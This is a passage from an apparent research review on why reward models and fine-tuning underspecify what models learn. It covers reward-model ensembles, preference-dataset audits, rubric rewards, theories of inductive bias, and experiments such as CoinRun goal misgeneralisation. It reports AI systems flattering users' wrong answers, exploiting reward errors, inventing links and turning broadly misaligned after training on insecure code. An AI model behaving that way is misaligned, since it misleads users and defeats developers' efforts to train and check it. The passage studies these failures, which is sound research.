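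When Tien's team removed the joint angles and speeds from the reaching task's inputs, the robot did much better, and accuracy on held-out pairs also rose slightly. Some training pairs must therefore have contained evidence against those features, but it was too weak for the reward model to drop them. Across the experiments, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to the robot's performance, and some reward models with accuracy above 99% still produced bad policies.

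Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the same weakness in language models. They pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations, and writing summaries that stay faithful to their source. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, mean accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

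The reward models disagreed much more about which answer was best. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time, at every size and for both Reddit summaries and conversations. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers much lower than reward models from the same run as the one that chose them. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the models had agreed beforehand, since two models that are each right 71% of the time can disagree on up to 58% of the pairs. The stronger evidence is that the reward models' rankings of a policy's answers diverged further as RLHF went on, especially when the penalty for leaving the starting policy was small.

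### What averaging several reward models fixes

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and tried the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the scores of answers the models disagree on. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This suggests that pretraining partly determines how a reward model extrapolates, so repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds samples only some of the ways it could extrapolate.

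All members of an ensemble can also share a mistake. Policies trained against the ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and the assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward. This solves the problem if the average equals the true reward, but if every member overvalues 100 words by one point, the average does too, however many members there are.

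In the length example, an ensemble would therefore help only if its members had learned different weightings. They would then disagree over a short correct answer and a long wrong one, which would show a developer which pairs to send to raters. If they all had the same bias towards length, they would agree, and the developer would get no warning.

### Raters who want different things

Comparisons can also be ambiguous because the reward model isn't given the raters' identities. Suppose 60% of the judgements favour a blunt answer over a gentle one. Every rater might be nearly indifferent and choose the blunt answer six times out of ten, or 60% of raters might always prefer the blunt answer and 40% the gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same difference in reward, log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, in both cases, even though in the second the blunt answer is wrong for 40% of people. Additional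 anonymous judgements would not distinguish the two cases, but asking the same raters again would, because nearly indifferent raters would often change their choice.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this problem hidden context, meaning that raters base their choices on information the reward model doesn't receive. It proposes estimating a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal hidden context, and a developer can then avoid answers that might be very bad for some people, even if their average value is high. The paper links hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse. The range doesn't show what the hidden information was, so someone would still have to collect it before a model could give each user the right answer.

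### Finding what a preference dataset rewards

These experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed the problem in models that are small by current standards. More recent work tries to identify which properties a particular dataset or reward model favours, so that people can decide which to keep. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this before preference training begins. Their main test case is Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 usable preference pairs that was used to train the Olmo models.

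They run the answers through a language model and analyse its internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Their procedure for the whole dataset has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 clusters, for example one for text about Judaism and Christianity.
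2. Group preference pairs whose answers activate similar clusters, ignoring which answer the rater chose.
3. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a cluster is active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep only the results that point in the same direction in both halves of the data.

The second step ignores the raters' choices because groups based on them would build in the expected result. The comparison in the third step removes effects that run through the whole dataset. For instance, chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. A second version of the procedure groups the pairs by prompt, so it can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing only dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless ones.

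Bhalla's team then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and checked the predictions. For the whole-dataset version, predicted changes in the feature clusters accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual changes. The figure was 58% for the version based on prompts, where a group often contains only about 0.1% of the data. The method also found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Other pairs rewarded flattering replies to users' physics theories and links to resources on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links the trained model produced were invented. The pairs that reward unsafe compliance are misspecified, while a preference for bold text or emoji is closer to underspecification, because the chosen answers may be better for other reasons and just happen to contain more formatting.

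### Explaining away an unwanted property

Bhalla and colleagues also give a formal account of how to stop a model from learning such a property. They treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and bold text. If bold text goes along with being chosen, it gets a positive contribution whether or not any rater cared about it. To remove a concept u, they first measure how much more likely an answer becomes when something else already pushes the model towards u:

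A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the push towards u) − log π₀(y | x).

The push can be a change to the model's activations or an instruction in the prompt, as in inoculation prompting. They then multiply the difference in A between the chosen and rejected answers by a strength λ, and add the result to the difference in implicit rewards inside the DPO formula. If a pair needs a total difference of 2 to fit the raters' choices and bold text already supplies 1.5, the policy has to learn only the remaining 0.5. This is an example of "explaining away", in which finding one cause for an observation leaves less reason to infer another. Developers can get a similar effect by subtracting a score for the concept from the reward, or by removing the examples or words that contain it.

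The derivation assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but in the length example, length and correctness occur together in every pair. If length accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points, the policy can therefore still get the other 0.5 from either one. If length accounts for all 2 points, the policy doesn't need to learn correctness either.

The experiments show the same limit. Bhalla's team tried to reduce bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time, but all their methods also reduced the other kinds of formatting. They also targeted four narrow behaviours, including the physics flattery and the invented links. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Results were better for refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting a concept score from the reward raised these refusals fairly consistently in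 four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests.

### Limiting what the reward can express

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reward to a weighted sum of scores, so anyone can read the weights and change them. The paper turns Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of separately scored behaviours and uses 89 of them.

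One experiment tested how biased labels spread by asking models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Preference labels that didn't fit the gender stereotype were flipped with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. Five ordinary neural reward models learned from 400 preference pairs, and the rubric reward from 200. Each reward then picked the answers used to fine-tune a language model. With the neural reward models, flipping more labels substantially increased the share of stereotyped job recommendations. With the rubric, that share changed little. The rubric scores whether an answer treats people differently by gender but not which gender benefits, so its weights cannot directly favour the stereotype.

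Flipped labels are a case of misspecification, but the experiment also tested underspecification. The biased labels concerned only jobs, so they fitted both "recommend stereotyped jobs" and "recommend whatever the stereotype suggests". Models trained with the neural rewards also gave more stereotyped film recommendations, which is consistent with the broader rule.

The rubric also revealed an unintended incentive in labels that nobody had tampered with. Gaebler's team asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to rank answers by the full constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the weights that best fitted its rankings included a positive one for sycophancy. That weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. After the team added a penalty for sycophancy, the fine-tuned models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. Training used poems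 and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to arguments. The team trained only one model per setting, on answers picked from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning would let a model search for answers that exploit errors in the scores, and a behaviour missing from the rubric could still spread if it correlates with one that is included.

### Describing a reward after training

Developers who already have an opaque reward model can try to describe it in words. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) starts from copies of a language model saved at several points during training. Another language model examines how the answers changed across these copies, focusing on prompts where the current description predicts the reward badly, and proposes new objectives. The method keeps the proposal that most reduces the prediction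 error, checks that other language models can score it consistently, and repeats. The result is a short weighted list of objectives.

Chen's team tested these lists by training new models on them. The new models earned more than 90% of the reward earned by models trained on the original reward model. In a case study on a small open reward model meant to promote helpfulness, one list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". The method found a misaligned objective of this kind in 58.8% of 34 runs, so a developer who ran it only once would have missed the problem about four times in ten. Asking a language model for a list in a single step never found one, and a list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1% of runs.

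A list can score highly in this test even when other lists fit just as well. If answers become both longer and more specific during training, lists that divide the weight differently between length and specificity can predict the reward equally well. To choose between them, a developer would need to use the original reward model to score answers that are long and vague, or short and specific. This takes much less work than collecting new human judgements, because the reward model can score as many answers as the developer writes.

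## Theories of how training picks one solution

Bayes' rule separates what the data contribute to a learner's conclusion from what the learner brings to them. For two solutions h₁ and h₂ and a dataset D,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)].

The last factor is the prior odds, the relative plausibility of the two solutions before the learner sees any data. Underspecified data don't change these odds, so a learner that starts out favouring "agree with the user" over "answer correctly" by 3 to 1 will still favour it by 3 to 1 after training.

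Some aspect of training must act as the prior, because a neural network doesn't store a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. If a training run were repeated 1,000 times with different random seeds, and 750 of the finished models agreed with users who are wrong while 250 corrected them, the odds would be 3 to 1 in favor of agreeing. No universal principle determines these odds. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning method a computer can run needs restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed on some kinds of data and fail on others. Researchers have proposed four sources for the assumptions that neural networks make: a preference for simple functions, the path that gradient descent takes, the earlier learning of easy features, and the characters that a language model learned to imitate in pretraining.

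### Simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. If some functions correspond to far more settings than others do, a network with random weights will usually compute one of those common functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this unevenness in a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of these functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The functions that appeared many times all had short descriptions. They extrapolated from the counts to estimate that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

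Description length here means how far a compression algorithm can shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. With K(f) for the description length of a function f, their theory puts a ceiling on its probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants for the network. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the ceiling. To get from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez's team assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, ends up spread roughly evenly over the settings of the weights that fit the data. The odds between two solutions that both fit would then be the same as in random networks.

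Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea by changing the strength of the bias toward simple functions. They used a type of network in which larger initial weights weaken this bias, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The networks with the strong bias did well when the target function was simple, while those with the weaker bias did much worse on the same targets. Both did badly when the target was complex.

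Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. That wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, times as many functions with 60 bits of complexity as with 20. If a function's probability halves with every bit, the two groups are equally likely overall. If it halves only with every second bit, each 20-bit function is a million times as likely as each 60-bit function, but the 60-bit group as a whole is a million times as likely as the 20-bit group.

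Whether simplicity favours the intended objective depends on the language used to describe the objectives. In the small case with 16 kinds of input, "agree with the user" gives the same reply to every kind. No rule is simpler, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong objective. But the GCD data also contain questions in which the user proposes no answer. "State the GCD" covers both cases with one instruction, whereas "agree with the user" needs a separate instruction for users who propose an answer. In a programming language with a built-in GCD command, the program that answers correctly is therefore shorter.

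Defenders of a universal notion of simplicity can reply that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg answers that for any particular string, the difference can still be as large as you like, depending on which languages you compare. If "answer correctly" is 10 bits shorter than its rival in one language, a translation that adds a few hundred bits could easily reverse the order. Sterkenburg accepts that Mingard's team found a real bias that resembles a popular compression algorithm, but he doubts that it approximates any universal preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues note that other measures of complexity give similar results, but those results concern small yes/no functions and don't provide a language for comparing two ways of treating a user.

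*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features that stop working outside the training context. Its remedy starts with a deliberately small network. If that network can solve a task that should be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

### The path of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps until the error is gone, so the solution it reaches depends on where it starts and which way it moves. For example, suppose a model adds up two weighted features that always occur together, one of size 3 and one of size 1. Its output is 3w₁ + w₂, and infinitely many pairs of weights produce the target output of 1.

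At each step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w₁ moves three times as far as w₂. Starting from zero, the weights are always some multiple k of (3, 1), and the output is 9k + k = 10k. It reaches 1 when k is 0.1, which gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The larger feature then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and the smaller one supplies 0.1. This is the minimum-norm solution, meaning that it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the pairs that fit. Its sum is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for using only the larger feature and 1 for using only the smaller.

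The table shows that the result changes if the weights don't start at zero. Its last column gives the output on a distinguishing example in which the larger feature keeps its sign and the smaller one flips.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Contribution of larger feature | Contribution of smaller feature | Output when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
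| 0, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three models have zero training error. In this kind of problem, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point, which in fine-tuning is the pretrained model.

For classification, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) analyses linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss. This loss falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing. The paper proves that their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes by the widest gap for weights of a given size. If the features are (3, 1) in one class and (−3, −1) in the other, that direction is again (3, 1), with the same 9 to 1 split. The starting point eventually stops mattering, but the error shrinks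 very slowly, like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so a short fine-tuning run would still depend heavily on where it began.

The 9 to 1 split depends on the features' sizes, much as description length depends on the language. If the smaller feature were ten times its current size, it would supply 92% of the output. In a deep network, these sizes come from the activations in earlier layers, which training also changes.

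Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that SGD is the main source of good generalisation. They note that networks also generalise well when trained with other algorithms, including some that don't use gradients, and that plain gradient descent comes within a few percentage points of SGD. But these comparisons use held-out examples from the same source as the training data, so two algorithms could score almost equally and still produce models that respond differently to a user who is wrong.

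### Features that are easier to learn

The split also becomes much more uneven when the model has more than one layer. A crude stand-in for two layers is to make each weight the square of a number that training adjusts, with both numbers starting at 0.01. Each number then grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and its feature, so the larger feature's lead compounds. By the time the model fits the target, the larger feature supplies more than 99.8% of the output, compared with 90% in the linear case, even though the smaller feature predicts the target just as reliably.

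In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) described a related effect, in which learning an easy feature shrinks the gradient available for learning others. With the usual classification loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. When an easy feature raises p from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.98, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so the model learns any other feature from that example 25 times more slowly.

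Starvation can matter even when the data contain evidence against the easy feature. Suppose the easy feature gives the right answer in 95 of 100 examples and a harder one gives it in all 100. The 95 examples soon contribute almost nothing to training, so the model has to learn the harder feature almost entirely from the remaining five. Something similar may have happened in Tien and colleagues' reaching task, where the reward model kept using joint angles even though some of the training pairs must have been evidence against them.

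*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A model can often predict text from a familiar phrase, a template or the topic, and learning one of these lowers the loss even if the model learns nothing about the reasoning in the text. In the GCD example that Wichers and colleagues printed, the assistant praises the user's answer before working anything out. The easiest way to predict the praise is to praise every time, because checking the answer first would take several steps of arithmetic and would never change the prediction in this dataset. The rest of the response still trains the model to do the arithmetic, which could explain how a model gets better at finding GCDs while also confirming more wrong answers.

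Saying that a model learned a feature because it was "easy" can be circular if researchers call the feature easy only after seeing that the model learned it, so they need a separate measure of ease. *Data Distribution as a Lever* offers one for whole examples, which is to train a smaller model for about a third of a pass through the data and see which examples it has already learned. The method then repeats or rephrases the other examples so that easy and difficult features are learned at more similar speeds. To compare two confounded features, a researcher could build a separate dataset for each, containing only that feature, and count the training steps needed to learn it. The count would depend on the starting model, because a feature that takes thousands of steps to learn from scratch may take very few if the model already represents it after pretraining.

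### Why pretrained networks have different biases

Pretraining alters all three influences. It moves the starting point away from random weights, so the share of random settings that compute a function no longer gives the probability that training will pick that function. It also determines which features the network already has and how large they are. For example, a pretrained model may already have a feature for whether an arithmetic claim is true, which later layers can read directly, whereas a network that starts from scratch has no such feature.

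Pretraining can also teach a way of learning. Griffiths and colleagues discuss meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems instead of one large one. Researchers have used it to give networks a chosen prior, and some of these networks can then learn a simple formal language from a few examples. Predicting text has a similar effect, because a model often has to work out a pattern from the beginning of a document to predict the rest. Networks trained from scratch, by contrast, often rely on shallow heuristics.

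Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) measured which kinds of function Qwen3 models favour when predicting from examples. They showed the models up to 49 points from a numerical function in the prompt and asked for the value at a new point. They then calculated which assumptions about the function would make the models' guesses most likely. The guesses fitted rough, jagged functions better than smooth ones. Part of this result is an artefact, because assuming a rough function allows a wider range of guesses. After a correction, smoother functions sometimes fitted better, but the guesses were still more consistent with functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on smooth functions shifted the guesses towards smoothness, so training can change the bias a model brings to its next learning problem.

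### Characters from pretraining

A model that predicts text well needs some representation of who is writing it. Researchers call the characters that a model can imitate personas. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

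P(p | x) is the weight on persona p given prompt x, and P(y | x, p) is the probability that persona p would give answer y. A question about software security puts more weight on a security engineer, and a child's question puts more on a teacher. Gilligan-Lee's team argue that if one persona fits all the examples, fine-tuning raises its weight on every prompt, including prompts on subjects the data never covered.

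Suppose a model mixes a careful checker, with a weight of 0.8, and a flatterer, with a weight of 0.2. The checker confirms a wrong answer 5% of the time and the flatterer 90% of the time, so the model confirms 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22% of wrong answers. In training conversations where the user is right, the two give the same verdict, but their wording may differ. If the flatterer praises reasoning the user never gave in 50% of its replies, and the checker does so in 5%, each training reply with such praise multiplies the odds in the flatterer's favour by 10. After two such replies, the flatterer has 96% of the weight, and the model confirms 87% of wrong answers. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this exactly, but the example shows how a detail of style could determine which solution a model learns when both fit the verdicts.

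In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training a model to give a particular answer, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because the Assistant should become more like that character. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this theory, which treats fine-tuning as nothing more than Bayesian updating on the training examples, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

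Their evidence includes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Both behaviors fit an author from that period, whereas a rule about bird names would not explain the answer about states. There is also evidence from inside the models. A sparse autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works after fine-tuning, and the direction in activation space that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters exists before fine-tuning starts. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

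They also argue that post-training is likely to reuse existing abilities, because nearly all of it consists of conversations in which the assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might, and a pretrained model can already imitate such people. Adapting that ability changes the model less than building a new one, so this part of the argument relies on gradient descent favouring solutions close to the pretrained model. This reasoning would be weaker if developers trained models for much longer, or on tasks unlike anything a person does.

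Some observations fit this account less well. Marks's team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a probability problem or with mass poisoning. The model continued the message with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model it came from usually gave the two results about equal probability. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's part as well as the Assistant's. Marks's team also cites work in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities, which reweighting existing characters wouldn't explain.

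A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If it hadn't, the commenter argued, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. A defender replied that the right comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Suppose one author in 1,000 is malicious, and malicious authors write such code ten times as often as others. Seeing the code then raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%. The account predicts an increase, but its size depends on those two numbers, which would have to be estimated for the pretrained model. The critic granted that the bird-name result was harder to explain away, and asked for surprising predictions made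 in advance.

The account is also hardest to apply to models unlike any character in the training text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account as roughly true but points out that pretraining data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI. Reinforcement learning that produced one would have to extrapolate the character far beyond the text, and nothing guarantees that it would do so in the way people want.

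### Where the accounts predict different outcomes

Each theory predicts that a different change to the maths assistant's training set-up would have a large effect, even if every verdict in the data stayed the same.

| Change | Account that predicts a large effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start an untrained network with larger random weights | Simple functions | More complicated rules among those that fit |
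| Double the size of the smaller feature (from 1 to 2) | Gradient descent | Its share of the output rises from 10% to 31% |
| Use numbers whose GCD is obvious | Easy features | More checking, because it is now almost as easy as copying |
| Remove the praise | Personas | Fewer wrong answers confirmed |

The accounts overlap, so a single result seldom shows which one is right. If two pretrained models learn different things from the same data, they may contain different personas, or one may represent correctness more strongly than the other. A commenter under the LessWrong post described a cleaner test with invented characters. A researcher would train a model on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and then fine-tune it only to like the beach. If the persona account is right, the model should also start to like football, and it is hard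 to see why simplicity or feature size would have that effect. Adding a second character, Sam, who likes the beach and basketball, would let the researcher measure the prior odds by varying how many documents describe each character.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a prediction about how far a learned behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). One behaviour was sycophancy, taught with the GCD data. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's average activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

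Zhao's team then trained a model with a "playful" system prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default, before teaching it sycophancy under the same prompt. Without this first step, the model confirmed wrong answers 26 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under others. The first step reduced that gap to about 6 points. Because the sycophancy data were the same both times, this is good evidence that the starting model matters. It is weaker evidence for personas, since any network trained by gradient descent might carry a behaviour over between prompts that produce similar activations.

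In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) varied the training method instead. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates lay close to a single line after a standard transformation of the percentages, even across model families. A steeper line means more of the behaviour spreads. In the model they examined most closely, changing the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, altered the slope by at most 0.13. Under a simple minimum-norm account, one would expect a larger effect, although the settings they tried may not have changed the final weights much.

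The choice of which layers to train made more difference. The slope for unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If fine-tuning merely reweighted personas according to the evidence in the examples, the choice of layers shouldn't matter, because the examples are the same. However, models trained to flatter users on legal questions became about as sycophantic on other subjects whether the training changed early or late layers, so an account that works for one behaviour may not carry over to another.

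## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data equally well

To find out which of two rules a model tends to learn, researchers build a training set in which both rules give the same label to every example. They train the model on this set, then test it only on examples that the two rules label differently. If there are only two possible labels, a model that follows the first rule on 90% of the test examples must follow the second on the other 10%. Unless it is due to chance, such a lopsided result must come from the model's inductive bias.

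Much of the work that established this method used models that are now old and small. Their small size is also an advantage, because it let researchers repeat the training hundreds of times.

### Sixteen examples in a prompt

In January 2023, Si and colleagues ran the test on two versions of GPT-3. These were davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which also had instruction tuning (training to follow users' instructions). Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and two rules fitted all of them. One rule was always the task that the dataset was made for, such as judging whether a review is positive. The other used a property that happened to match it, such as the review's length. The model then labelled 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed. Si's team averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

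| Dataset's own rule | Competing rule | Base model follows the dataset's rule | Instruction-tuned model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | Does it end with an exclamation mark or a full stop? | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Is the review positive? | Is it short or long? | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Is the review positive? | Does it come from a film site or a restaurant site? | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Which genre is the text? | 11.5% | 65.9% |
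| Does one sentence imply another? | Do all words of the second sentence appear in the first? | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Is the answer to the question yes? | Is the passage short or long? | 37.8% | 74.6% |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation and length. On sentence pairs and questions, the base model usually followed the shallower property and the instruction-tuned model usually followed the dataset's own rule. Instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, as Si and colleagues point out, so the instruction-tuned model may have recognised these ones. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, which is another possible cause of the difference in their behaviour.

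They then tried four ways of moving the models towards a chosen rule: replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", putting an instruction at the top of the prompt, adding a one-sentence explanation to each example, and swapping half of the 16 examples for distinguishing ones. The table shows the average change in percentage points. The columns for the dataset's rule leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

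| Change to the prompt | Towards the dataset's rule: base | Towards the dataset's rule: tuned | Towards the competing rule: base | Towards the competing rule: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Eight distinguishing examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

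Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well on the instruction-tuned one. Results also varied widely between rules, which the averages don't show. In the instruction-tuned model, eight distinguishing examples raised use of the review's source from 7.6% to 99.3%, but use of punctuation only from 0.9% to 2.0%. Explanations raised use of punctuation to 49.5%.

The punctuation result is hard to explain as ordinary learning from evidence, because the sentiment rule gives the wrong label for half of the examples in that prompt. Suppose a learner assumes that one label in ten is a mistake. Each example on which the two rules disagree then multiplies the odds in favour of punctuation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and eight of them multiply the odds by about 43 million. A learner that still preferred sentiment would need to have started with odds of more than 43 million to one in favour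 of sentiment. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task instead of working out the relation between inputs and labels. Fine-tuning should be less prone to this, since it keeps changing the weights as long as the examples don't fit.

### More pretraining and fewer surface rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 20 text classification tasks. In each task, a linguistic rule and a surface rule fit the training data equally well. In one, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence labelled 0 had neither property. They then tested the model on sentences with only one of the two properties.

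A model might follow the surface rule only because it can't detect the linguistic one. To check this, Warstadt's team also fine-tuned each model on nine unambiguous control tasks, each involving a single property, and dropped the results of models that failed the relevant control. Most models passed, including some pretrained on only 1 million words, but those models still chose the surface rule when both rules fit the training data. Models needed much more pretraining to tend to use the linguistic property than to represent it.

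The team also replaced a small share of the training sentences with contrast examples that supported the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these examples to adopt that rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of contrast examples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
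| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often at 0%, though the surface rule still won much of the time |

On a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalisation, 10 contrast examples among about 10,000 training sentences (0.1%) were enough for the model with the most pretraining to favour the linguistic rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed about 100. The preference also depended on which rules were paired. Without any contrast examples, most models favoured the linguistic rule over sentence length, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over the linguistic rule.

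The last row of the table comes from the public RoBERTa model, which was also trained on news and web pages, so its stronger preference may not be due to the quantity of training data alone. The smaller models were all trained on the same mix of Wikipedia and books, so the trend among them doesn't have this problem.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, the two rules can be two goals an agent might pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all of the roughly 100,000 training levels. When the researchers put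 the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct in every level, so the cause is underspecification rather than misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of the problem.

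Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) made the agents far more likely to go for it. Agents trained without such levels still missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they hadn't ignored it completely.

A small amount of variety doesn't always work this well. In another experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco's team let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere by then. In a third experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

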